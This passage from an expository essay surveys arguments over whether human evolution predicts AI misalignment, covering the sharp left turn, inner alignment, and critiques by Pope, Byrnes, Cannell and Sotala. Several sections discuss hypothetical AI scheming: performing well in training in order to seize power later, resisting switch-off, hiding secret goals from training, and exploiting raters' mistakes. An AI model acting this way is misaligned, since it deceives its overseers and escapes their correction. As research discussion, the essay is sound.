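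Soares wasn't predicting that the system would have to rewrite its own code, since humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their brains. He also didn't think the problem was beyond human ability. He was pessimistic largely because it seemed to him that almost nobody was working on it, and in a follow-up essay he went through research proposals of the time to explain why he thought so.

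### Why abilities might generalise further than goals

Soares compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many directions. Different tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making useful plans, much as problems about apples and money teach the same arithmetic. But what a system uses its reasoning *for* is what he calls a free parameter, and he argues that no similar well draws it towards what the developers want.

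Suppose a delivery robot has a map that wrongly shows a closed bridge as open. It will arrive late whatever it is delivering, so training on almost any delivery corrects the map. Now suppose the robot is meant to go to hospitals, but its learned goal is to go to buildings with red roofs, and every hospital in training has a red roof. It arrives on time, so training doesn't correct its goal. Outside training, its accurate map will help it reach red-roofed buildings that aren't hospitals.

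Training also fails to correct any false belief that makes no difference to the training cases, so the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. If the robot never needed the bridge during training, training would not teach it that the bridge was closed. The better argument for an asymmetry is about what happens after training. A clever robot that reaches the closed bridge will notice its mistake and correct it, since a true belief helps it get what it wants. But if it learns that people wanted it to go to hospitals, it has no reason of its own to change its destination.

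Soares adds that some of the developers' safeguards, such as a willingness to be switched off, will get in the way of almost any goal. This repeats Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on the analogy with human evolution.

People can keep correcting an AI's goal after training, as long as the AI lets them. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. The review traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much people supervise an AI and how much it acts on its own, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

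### From one case to a forecast

Soares writes that alignment will "predictably" fail to generalise. Human evolution alone can't support that word. Suppose someone has no idea how often a process that creates a general intelligence gives it the wrong goal, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Before seeing any cases, they should put the chance of a wrong goal at 1/2. After one case with a wrong goal, the standard formula gives

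(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

This is a real change, but it is far from near-certainty, and it assumes that training an AI is another trial of the same kind. Eight billion people don't count as more trials, because they all inherited their drives from the same history.

Soares acknowledged in passing that AI training differs greatly from evolution because people can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written several long reports on AI risk, gave this difference more weight in a discussion with him. Nobody was watching early humans for signs that their goals were diverging from fitness, or designing environments to correct them, so Carlsmith didn't see evolution as especially strong evidence of how hard the problem is for developers who are intelligently trying to avoid it.

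One reader of Soares's essay similarly observed that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between building an AI and human evolution. Citing the human case can't establish whether a particular proposal does so successfully. The reader also asked why raising a child shouldn't count as a real example of developing an intelligence. That example is much more encouraging, although evolution has already prepared a child's brain to learn from its parents.

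Soares's forecast also requires abilities to improve abruptly, and he again used humans as his example. Humans invented machines that fly higher and carry more than any animal, and trends that had been almost flat turned sharply upward. He listed some objections, including that natural selection is an unintelligent optimiser and that the decisive change was the invention of culture, which AI systems would inherit from us. He chose not to argue against them, writing that refusing to believe in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it, which is true but gives no reason to believe the problem exists.

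It is also hard to see what evidence could count against the prediction in advance. Soares gave little weight to language models' good answers to moral questions. Chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he saw no reason why a chimp with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for fitness. He was right that understanding a value differs from holding it. But he conceded that, on his view, people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably remain so until it was too late. He thought a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify those levels.

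Ronny Fernandez, another writer on AI safety, liked comparisons with evolution only as illustrations and doubted that they had convinced the people who used them. His own argument was that an ideal agent has a short description and human values have a long one, so few of the many routes to a general intelligence lead to one that we would be happy to have built. He reached much the same conclusion as Soares without appealing to evolution, but his argument doesn't explain why people failed to adopt even a target as simple as inclusive fitness.

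### Cases for AI risk that need evolution less

Other well-known arguments from these years treated evolution as one illustration among several, or left it out of the main argument. Writing about the risks of deep learning in 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra relied mainly on a comparison with hiring. An eight-year-old who has inherited a vast company must choose an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some want to please the child in the short term, and others have plans of their own, but all can do well at the interview. The comparison shows how good performance can conceal different motives, and it would work equally well if people did maximise their fitness. It does not show how often training would produce models with each kind of motive.

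Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI breaks the case for catastrophe into a series of premises, the first being that people will be able to build capable AI systems that make plans. Evolution is relevant to the premise that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. But none of the premises is about evolution, and a reader could assess each on other grounds. Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann (2022) base their case on how developers train AI systems, particularly with rewards from human raters. They argue that such training could teach a system to exploit the raters' mistakes, and to form goals that extend beyond its training and give it reasons to seek power. Their argument doesn't depend on the example of human evolution either.

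Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether an AI might perform well in training as a way to gain power later. He called such an AI a "schemer", a term he took from Cotra. His basic argument was that performing well in training may be a good way to gain power, and that if it is, a very wide range of goals would motivate an AI to do so. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to fill the world with statues could both have reason to behave well until nobody could stop them. He argued that the goals that would lead to equally good performance without scheming are much more specific.

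This argument does not depend on human evolution. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent if developers use ordinary methods to train an AI that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. Hubinger and colleagues had also given two of his reasons why scheming might not happen: it requires extra reasoning, and training might correct a goal before the system can protect it. Carlsmith added that training might keep changing the system's goals even if it behaved well, so it would gain less by pretending.

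His number is a judgment rather than a measurement, but researchers can investigate parts of the argument behind it in AI systems. For example, they can test whether a system's goals survive further training.

### What deep learning changed

Yudkowsky and Soares still described AI as a maximiser, as in the older argument, but they changed the account of where its goal comes from. The introduction to MIRI's version of "AGI Ruin" repeats Bostrom's claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and still uses the paperclip machine as its example. What Soares calls the free parameter is the final goal in Bostrom's account, except that training sets it and the developers don't know what goal results.

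Yudkowsky also kept a version of the older worry that people would specify the wrong goal. In this version, the error is in the reward signal that mistaken or deceived people produce, rather than in a line of code. For him, deep learning added a second way for an AI to get a bad goal, a failure of inner alignment. Evolution became more important to the case for AI risk because it illustrates this second way.

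The human example fits the maximiser less well. Yudkowsky told Ngo that humans contain only "fragments of consequentialism", meaning that parts of the mind search for actions that bring about some result, and together they imperfectly resemble a single planner. So evolution not only gave people the wrong goals but also gave them many goals, which they pursue inconsistently. If training an AI turns out like human evolution, we should expect something similar, at least at first.

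Yudkowsky thought this untidiness would fade as minds became more capable. He mentioned the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped develop the theory of utility functions and whose interests went well beyond mathematics. One brilliant man is weak evidence for a trend, and knowing about utility functions doesn't make a person maximise one. Ngo replied that if minds of roughly human ability have many features that look strange on Yudkowsky's account, such features are more likely in AI systems than Yudkowsky supposed. In 2023 Carlsmith allowed that an AI's goals might be a tangle of habits and impulses that nobody could cleanly separate from its abilities. He thought a schemer would find such goals harder to protect from further training.

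## The objection that evolution and training work differently, 2021 to 2025

Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply that human evolution is a poor guide to AI training because a genome holds little information. Between 2021 and 2025, several researchers developed that reply into a much more detailed objection, based on what each process alters. Natural selection alters genomes, which build brains with some inborn reactions and rewards. Each brain then learns for decades without selection adjusting it, even if the person uses contraception. Gradient descent, by contrast, alters the network that does the acting, so when a network gives a bad answer in training, the next step changes the parameters that produced that answer.

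Selection therefore influenced people's wants only indirectly, and the critics argue that this is why people don't want to spread their genes. If the critics are right, we can learn little from human evolution about what gradient descent will do.

### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, giving the genome 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the whole genome did nothing but wire the brain, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. A neural network with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 260 times as much as the genome. Gradient descent can adjust all of those parameters at every step.

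Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used a comparison like this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) to argue that people acquire almost all their knowledge after birth. He later added a correction, because the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information. For example, a hundred trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thought his conclusion held, even on very cautious assumptions.

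At these sizes, selection could not have set an adult's values synapse by synapse. It could shape the kinds of cells in a brain, the rules by which they connect and learn, and the signals that count as rewards. A liking for sweetness is fairly easy to build this way because it can start from a receptor on the tongue. Friendship is harder because, as Bostrom had observed about love, a brain has to form the concept of another person from experience, and a genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it.

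The genome's size alone doesn't explain why people have no desire for inclusive fitness. Its 750 megabytes could hold more than a thousand long novels, and inclusive fitness can be defined in a sentence. The harder problem is attaching a desire to a concept that no ancestral brain contained. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, argued in 2022 that selection couldn't have done this, because it can only favour traits that vary. Since none of our ancestors thought about inclusive fitness, they couldn't differ in how much they valued it.

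This objection is a stronger version of the answer Ngo gave Yudkowsky, and it concerns claim 1, that selecting for one thing can yield a mind that wants others. The claim remains true of humans. But if the objection is right, it is true of them for a reason that doesn't apply to an AI that has read a great deal about honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest. The more general worry, that many goals fit the same training record, remains unanswered.

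### The genome as source code

Byrnes mainly disputed a picture of how people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He split the evolution analogy into three parts. First, an automated "outer" process searches for an "inner" algorithm. Second, the outer process does the real design work, so people who look at the result have little idea how it works. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes expected AGI to lack at least one of these features.

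He preferred to compare the genome with the code that programmers write for a learning system, and evolution with the programmers. A person's lifetime of learning then corresponds to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained system.

Byrnes based part of his case on history. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed flying machines over many generations, and people had written all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He thought this made sense because automated search is best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm works on a few simple principles but may need weeks on a supercomputer, so a search that had to run each candidate from scratch would get through very few.

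He also expected a system designed by blind search to run slowly. If a network can only multiply matrices and needs something like computer memory, training may build a crude imitation of memory out of matrix multiplications. A programmer who knew what the system needed would use the memory already on the chip.

Byrnes allowed for one case in which the evolution analogy might hold. Training could produce a network that already knows a lot about the world and can keep learning without limit, by methods its developers don't understand. He doubted that this would happen, partly because a network that starts out knowing the answers has less need to learn. Developers would also have to solve open-ended learning twice, once in the training algorithm and once inside the network. But he called this probably the weakest part of his case-by-case argument. GPT-3 could already do some of this, since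 it could work some things out from the text it was given. The leading AI systems are still trained networks of this general kind, so the exception now matters a good deal.

Byrnes expected very difficult inner alignment problems on both routes and had no idea which would make safe AI easier to build, and he did not mean the essay to be reassuring. He challenged the comparison behind all four claims but left open whether they are true of AI for other reasons.

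### What people learn to want in a lifetime

In 2022, Pope and another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, proposed studying how people acquire their values. Their example was the problem of building an AI that wants to produce real diamonds rather than fool its own sensors. Researchers had approached this problem by imagining idealised mathematical agents. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so something in those people's brains and experience must explain why, whereas an idealised agent that cares about diamonds may be impossible to build.

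Pope also argued that human lifetimes provide much more evidence than evolution does about how an AI's values will relate to its training. Our species evolved only once, but billions of people have grown up with somewhat different brains, rewards and surroundings. Researchers can also observe people as they learn, but they can no longer observe the ancestral environment. He roughly estimated that our expectations should rest 60 percent on human learning, 4 percent on evolution and the rest on other sources. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

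The two mappings compare as follows.

| | Evolution compared with training | Lifetime learning compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Natural selection | Learning in one brain after birth |
| Training objective | Inclusive fitness | Inborn rewards, along with the brain's errors of prediction |
| The developers' code | No clear counterpart | The genome |
| What the process adjusts | Genomes, which then build brains | The brain that acts |
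| Number of cases | One species | Billions of people, who share most of their genes |
| The gap | People don't aim to spread their genes | People don't aim to get as much reward as possible |

Pope acknowledged the gap in the last column. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave their brain the greatest possible reward but killed someone in their family. The rewards they received while growing up led them to love particular people, and they keep acting on that love even when something else would bring more reward. Adults are therefore adaptation-executers with respect to reward as well as fitness, so claim 1 still holds under the new mapping.

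But this gap looks narrower and easier to predict. Someone who grew up happily with dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope thought this would remain true if the person became very powerful. If he is right, the evolutionary comparison overstates how hard it is to predict what a mind will want (claim 2). The part of claim 4 about growing capability is also weaker, though nobody has tested this by giving an ordinary person that much power.

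A gap between what an AI is rewarded for and what it wants can also be good. If developers reward an AI whenever it seems honest, it might come to value honesty for its own sake. It would then want what the developers hoped for, even though it hadn't adopted the reward as its goal. But it could also come to value *seeming* honest. The human case shows that learning can produce a gap, but we need to know more about the learning process to predict which of the two an AI would value.

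Several readers doubted that human learning was as encouraging as Turner and Pope suggested. One pointed out that people have roughly equal power, and that we often treat animals, which have much less, rather badly. The same reader argued that a person who had been able to destroy all opposition since childhood might not care much about others. Pope replied that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight also work for aircraft that can. He thought we had to understand how caring develops before deciding whether it would scale up. This is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't evidence that caring would scale up.

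Another reader asked what the goal of human learning is supposed to be. If human values are simply whatever people learn, then it isn't impressive that people learn them. This is a weakness of the second mapping, which has no obvious counterpart to the developers' intentions. Parents come closest, but they don't design their children's reward systems. A third reader suggested that selection produced desires for things such as sex and sugary food because these desires were easy to instil, and because millions of lives allowed for a lot of trial and error. Developers may not be able to settle for easy targets if only a difficult one is safe.

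### Culture and the human leap

Pope turned to capabilities in a 2023 essay on Soares's prediction of a sharp left turn. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, awarded the essay a $50,000 first prize in a contest, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

Pope thought culture explained the sudden growth of human abilities on which Soares had modelled his prediction. In most species, he argued, animals learn a lot, but that learning is lost when they die, and only changes in the genome carry over. Humans also pass on part of what they learn. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion, while selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

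On this account, nearly everything that animals learned had been lost during evolution, and our ancestors advanced rapidly when they found a way to keep some of it. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than starting millions of small learners and deleting them, so Pope saw no comparable store of wasted learning for an AI to exploit suddenly. He compared evolution to a car company run by lunatics who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but this gives other manufacturers no reason to think that theirs will.

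Pope also objected to how the evolution analogy handles distribution shift. The analogy treats the modern world as the conditions a system meets after release, but a modern person's brain learned in the modern world. Pope concluded that ancestral and modern humans are like two systems trained separately on different data, rather than one trained system in two settings. This bears directly on claim 4. The communal nurseries of the kibbutzim fit his description, because the children grew up in the new conditions and formed their aversions there. Still, anyone who had designed the inborn mechanism to prevent inbreeding would have seen it misfire in new surroundings.

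The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He thought Pope's separate training runs should worry people, since developers will also train more capable systems with new data and methods. If the outcome depends heavily on the data and methods, success with today's systems doesn't guarantee success with later ones.

Mowshowitz also disputed the difference between culture and AI development. Pope had accepted that progress could still speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expected a smaller jump than the human one and more opportunity to experiment. To Mowshowitz, AI systems doing these things looked much like people working out how to teach others and preparing lessons for their children. If an AI could do research as well as a person, developers could run many fast copies of it,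 and he saw no reason why this couldn't speed up progress by orders of magnitude.

Another critic questioned Pope's historical account, noting that animals have many ways to pass on information without genes, including teaching, imitation, and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which may help with imitation. If our ancestors could already learn a lot from their parents, then gaining that ability may not have caused the leap. The critic suggested that culture began a new kind of selection among ideas, and that we understand this too poorly to rule out something similar in AI. Pope's figures can't settle the matter because they were rough assumptions.

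Mowshowitz's most general objection was to the word "no" in Pope's title. He argued that if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness, we would surely have been more optimistic about AI, so finding the opposite should make us at least a little less optimistic.

He is right about how evidence works, but the amount can be tiny. Take only the part about goals, and suppose we think it equally likely that training usually misses its target and that it usually hits it. If it usually misses, say there was a 99 percent chance that humans would end up not wanting fitness. If it usually hits, but our ancestors had no concept of fitness, the chance might still be 95 percent. Learning that humans don't want fitness then raises the probability that training usually misses from 50 percent to

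0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51 percent

If humans had turned out to want fitness, the probability would have dropped to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17 percent. That result would have taught us more because it would have been more surprising. Both results depend on the invented figure of 95 percent. Replacing it with 50 percent raises the probability, given that humans don't want fitness, from 51 to 66 percent. Pope's argument about missing concepts is a reason to choose a high figure, and Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably choose a lower one.

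### Seeing inside a network and correcting it

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued in late 2023 that AI systems are easier to control than people. Byrnes answered them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), where he reported that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent.

Parents and animal trainers can only influence a brain from outside, with rewards, punishments and examples. Developers can adjust every parameter of a network directly, which is why Pope and Belrose called it a "white box", and they can run experiments on it that nobody could run on a person. Pope and Belrose thought AI should be an easier case, since most children turn out reasonably well even though parents have much weaker tools.

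Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the parameters is very different from understanding them. He thought the slow progress of research on the inner workings of networks undermined the hope that access provides. Pope replied in a comment that Soares had misunderstood the argument, which was about the method of correction. That method works better with direct access to the parameters, he said, even if nobody knows how the system works inside.

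Pope's distinction matters because gradient descent regularly fixes faults that nobody has understood. But it can only fix faults that affect the score. The delivery robot that had learned to seek red roofs scored perfectly in training, so gradient descent would not have changed its parameters, despite having direct access to them. Developers would have to find the problem by looking inside the network or by testing the robot with a hospital whose roof isn't red. White-box access therefore helps more with claim 1 than with claim 4, which concerns a gap that doesn't appear until later.

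Pope and Belrose also thought that gradient descent would tend to dismantle a secret plan in a network, because the network could use the same parameters to improve its score. Byrnes replied that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He expected future AI to learn more like a brain does, and thought nearly all of their argument would fail if it did. Belrose denied that the argument depended on AI resembling a language model. Byrnes also said that even an easy technical solution might not prevent disaster, since competition could lead people to build AI without using it.

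### Dense and sparse feedback

*The Standard Analogy* (Zack Davis, 2024) presents the dispute as a dialogue between the optimistic Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia's best argument is that training can provide much more feedback than natural selection. Selection measures little more than how many copies of a gene survive, and doesn't indicate which of an animal's thousands of actions helped. Animals can do well on such a measure in many ways, so the drives they evolve depend on accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers, by contrast, can give a network billions of examples of exactly what it should do. A language model receives a separate correction for almost every word of its training text.

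Doomimir points out that developers then train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for responses that people like. Simplicia answers that this stage usually makes small changes to a model that already imitates human writing, and that developers often penalize the model for straying too far from the original. Her answer depends on how developers divide up the training. If they gave a system a single reward at the end of a project lasting months, the feedback would be sparse again, and the system's habits could depend much more on whatever happened to work.

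The two also disagree about what dense feedback proves. Simplicia mentions a network trained on a kind of arithmetic, which researchers later found had learned a real method for doing the sums. Doomimir accepts the example but denies that human values will be as easy to learn. When Simplicia says that language model training seems to be working, he replies that developers have selected the models for seeming good to them. Early humans would also have looked well adapted to spreading their genes. This is claim 4, and more feedback of the same kind doesn't answer it if good behaviour and behaviour that only looks good get the same feedback.

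Simplicia has a better reply to claim 2. She thinks aliens could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun, but only by studying our ancestors' drives as well as what selection favoured. Doomimir agrees that sensible aliens would have predicted this, but expects they would also predict something very strange for language models. So both accept that a mind's wants are predictable in principle, but they disagree about whether people currently know enough to predict an AI's.

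### Evolution as the engineer

In his 2025 review of the arguments about the sharp left turn, Byrnes kept his comparison between a genome and source code but added a role for evolution. He imagined evolution as an engineer called Ev, who designs the human brain and its inborn drives and then leaves people to learn. Ev corresponds to the programmers of a future AI, and a person's lifetime corresponds to the AI's training.

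Ev gave people a taste for certain foods and a drive to explore, which at first helped them find meals and learn about their surroundings. Their descendants invented ice cream and video games, and some of them now explore imaginary worlds without leaving the house. The worry in claim 4 therefore applies even under the mapping that critics of the evolution analogy prefer, because people can learn and invent things that take them far outside the conditions their drives were designed for.

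Unlike Pope, Byrnes thought AI had not yet been through the important transition. Over the past 100,000 years, people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and without anyone giving them better training data. They did it by coming up with ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them. Language models had improved because their developers made them larger and gave them better training data. In early 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not do all three steps to any significant degree, since what a model worked out in a conversation did not change its parameters. He expected future systems to learn in this open-ended way, and thought the good behaviour of existing models couldn't settle how those systems would act.

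Byrnes granted that developers have advantages over Ev, because they can look inside a system and intervene after its training has begun. One reader replied that developers also give AI systems far more detailed guidance than Ev gave with a few crude drives. The reader expected progress to be gradual enough for developers to correct each generation of models before building the next. Byrnes agreed that the transition might take years, but feared that people would waste the time.

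Another reader argued that much of Ev's design had lasted. People still avoid pain and injury, although the danger now comes more often from cars than from predators. The reader expected that an AI trained just as strongly not to kill people would also keep that aversion as its abilities grew. This is a fair use of the human example, and Garfinkel had made a similar point about fire. But nerves in the skin can detect a burn regardless of what a person believes or when they live, whereas an AI's aversion to killing would depend on what it counted as a person and as killing. A system that kept learning could revise those concepts.

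## The objection that humans did not fail evolution's test, 2022 to 2026

Pope and Byrnes disputed how closely training resembles natural selection. Other critics accepted the comparison for the sake of argument but questioned whether humans had turned out badly by evolution's standards, since there are more than eight billion of us. A third group thought evolution had no such standards, because selection never aimed at fitness.

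### Counting people

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), a reply to Soares's prediction, makes the boldest case that humans succeeded by evolution's standard. Cannell measures success by how many copies exist of the genes that define a species. He scores the expected result for a typical great ape species as 1 and puts humans above 10,000. If such a species had 200,000 members, eight billion people would score 40,000. He gives a score of zero to extinction and to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Cannell therefore sees the rapid growth of human abilities, which Soares used as a warning, as a triumph.

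Cannell accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", meaning that he criticises one detail of a design, in this case contraception, without checking how well the whole design performs. Cannell argues that a brain running on 20 watts would do badly if it had to reason about inclusive fitness before every act, so people have many overlapping drives instead. Some people pursue descendants deliberately, such as nobles obsessed with their bloodlines. Cannell expects that the genes behind this desire would spread if the other drives failed too often.

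He also proposes looking for the ruins of other species that built cities and then died out, which we should find if high intelligence often led a species to stop reproducing. Nobody has found any. But as far as anyone knows, only humans have ever built cities, so the evidence is still the single case that Soares relied on, a species that hasn't died out yet.

### Numbers and shares

A commenter called TekhneMakre replied that selection within a species favours gene variants that become more common *relative to their rivals*, whatever happens to the total population. Suppose each member of a species leaves 1.2 offspring on average, and a new variant gives its carriers 0.1 more. The variant also makes life harder for everyone, and if the whole species carried it, this harm would reduce each member's offspring by 0.4. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the variant spreads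 to the whole species. Each member then leaves 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.9 offspring, and the population shrinks by a tenth in each generation.

Someone on Cannell's side objected that, by this measure, a variant could cut a population from a million to ten and still get a perfect score if all ten carried it. Such a variant would spread, even though this sounds absurd as a definition of success. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, which would protect against some of these disasters. TekhneMakre thought this kind of selection had contributed very little to the design of humans. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat goes further, arguing in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* that selection of collectives is a by-product of selection on individuals. If he is right, a growing population is not evidence of a separate process working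 for the good of the species.

*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that maximising a share of the species' descendants, rather than their absolute number, may occur only in species that reproduce sexually. Humans reproduce sexually, so this doesn't make Cannell's measure right for them. TekhneMakre did acknowledge that the two measures nearly agree while a population has room to grow.

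People do much worse when judged by shares, since the birth records show many of them leaving fewer descendants than they could. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written debate with TekhneMakre, Cannell replied that individual failure is normal and in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce. TekhneMakre answered that it matters whether an individual tried to reproduce. A bull elephant seal without a harem has probably fought for one, whereas most men who could father many children by donating sperm have no interest in doing so. Cannell pointed to men who go to extraordinary lengths to donate, but they are rare.

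In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, defended human success in broader terms. She suggested that selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, and that humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. The writer Gwern called this group selection under another name, because nothing in the equations for changes in gene frequency favours total existence.

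Another reader of Grace's essay had a better objection, which also applies to Cannell. Surviving and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, as Omohundro had argued, so we should expect capable creatures to do both. The human population grew because people wanted food and healthy children, and this happened to produce more copies of their genes. The reader would be much more optimistic about AI if developers only needed it to do something that would serve its own goals anyway.

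Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AI systems, whose different faults would partly cancel out. He compared a single AI that suddenly took over the world to a medieval person who did so by magic. He gave human genes a 50 to 90 percent chance of still doing reasonably well under that person, and said the corresponding risk from AI was clearly high. So even by his account, the size of the human population is little reassurance if one system gets far ahead.

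### Valuing children and valuing fitness

A year before Cannell's essay, Soares wrote about why humans aren't fitness maximisers, after several people disputed the point with him. He distinguished the modest claim that people don't literally aim at inclusive fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things from the stronger claim that the future would not be very good if an AI valued goodness only the way people value fitness.

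To support the modest claim, Soares imagined someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that calculates where to find safety and food. The mechanism would do everything the enjoyment did for your fitness, but better. A fitness-maximiser would accept, but Soares wouldn't, and he expected his readers to feel the same. He also asked whether you would agree to be killed if your atoms went into a machine that spread your genes as effectively as possible.

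Most parents care very much about their children, which seems close to caring about fitness. Soares asked whether parents would stop caring if their children transferred their minds to silicon and no longer had genomes. He thought they wouldn't, so parents must value the children themselves rather than fitness. The distinction makes little difference in ordinary life, but a powerful AI could create conditions in which a similar distinction in its own goals mattered enormously.

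*The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects the analogy but partly agrees with its conclusion. The essay disputes what "spreading genes" means. A gene can be a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, a sense that goes back to Gregor Mendel. Most cells don't make spare copies of their DNA, although doing so would take very few resources, because selection favours the spread of traits, not molecules. The essay argues that most people want a future full of people who resemble them, and so are somewhat aligned with the spread of their genes.

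If only traits count, silicon children who inherited their parents' traits might be an evolutionary success. One of Grace's readers thought such questions have no right answer. Past selection acted on genes made of DNA, which fits both a definition of fitness that counts only DNA and one that counts anything heritable. But wanting humanity to continue differs from wanting one's own traits to displace other people's, and selection within a species works through such displacement. Someone who would be just as happy for the neighbours to have the grandchildren is not aiming at fitness under either definition.

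The essay also suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because our ancestors would have spent less time on the community life and invention that later fed billions. A commenter found this impossible to test, whereas the number of babies people have is easy to measure. That number is far higher than chance would produce but far below the maximum. The commenter thought either "aligned" or "misaligned" could describe this result, but would probably call an AI with the same relation to its training signal misaligned.

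### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk and psychology, argued in 2023 that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the target of selection. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths with a pale and a dark version of one gene. Of these, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps all 36 moths with two pale copies, 36 with one of each, and eight with two dark copies, and each moth kept passes on 100 copies of the gene. The pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45 (5,400 ÷ 120), and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

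The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two fitness numbers only measure how strongly. The arithmetic is the same when birds do the selecting. When soot blackened parts of industrial England, dark peppered moths became harder for birds to see and became common, and when the air cleared, pale ones took over again. Sotala inferred that selection favours different traits at different times and has no single lasting target. *Concepts of fitness and selection* argues similarly that under each of four definitions, including inclusive fitness, fitness measures the intensity of selection, and that biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning it.

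Selection can also make a population less fit on average. Suppose some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Trunks then spread until every plant has one. The trees shade one another and grow wood with energy that the bushes used for fruit, so each tree leaves fewer offspring than a bush did.

Sotala concluded that we should ask whether people still have the traits that selection favoured, and he thought they mostly do. People want sex, most want children, and they care for the children they have. In a 2022 survey he cited, only 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any. Foragers without modern contraception also limited their families, including by infanticide, so weighing children against other things is not new. If training an AI to care about people is like selecting humans to care about their offspring, the human record is mildly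 encouraging.

One critic replied that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already been through a dangerous and demanding pregnancy. The critic also asked why almost no men use sperm banks to have hundreds of children. Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them. This is a good explanation, but it is also an example of the danger described in claim 4 of the evolution analogy, that old desires persist while new surroundings change their results.

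Which trait selection favours also depends on how one describes the trait. Peppered moths went from pale to dark and back, but selection favoured "whatever colour birds overlook" throughout. Similarly, a tactic may stop working for a program learning to play Go once its opponents adapt, though the program is always rewarded for winning. Sotala replied that winning shapes the program consistently, whereas our ancestors never had a single explicit goal for selection to refine.

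### A defence without a fixed objective

The longest reply to Sotala accepted most of his biology but argued that the analogy doesn't need selection to have one constant objective, only to produce minds with *abstract drives*. Unlike a drive to breathe, which more or less specifies the behaviour, curiosity and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do about them, so their behaviour can change abruptly when their knowledge changes.

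The main example was the eradication of smallpox. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people founded international organisations, manufactured vaccines and eradicated this one. Their existing drives were enough to produce this, though an observer might have thought a new one had appeared. Selection had never favoured any of these particular actions.

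Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the motive, since they hated disease too, and might have cheered the doctors as heroes. Similarly, he argued, an AI's makers would probably be happy if its behaviour changed only in ways they recognised as serving the same values. He accepted a weak version of the argument, that an AI's behaviour might shift by some unknown amount, but rejected the strong version, that the human record shows it will shift catastrophically. His critic thought the weak version was enough.

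Sotala is right that human history doesn't establish the size of the shift. But a recognisable motive can still be dangerous. An ancient warrior would understand why a modern government wants to defeat a rival, but that desire is far more dangerous now that some governments have nuclear weapons.

### Whether selection has an objective

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the obvious objection that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. It concedes that one can restate the argument by comparing evolution with a loss function, and it accepts claim 1, the modest conclusion that a process which selects by some criterion can produce a mind with other goals.

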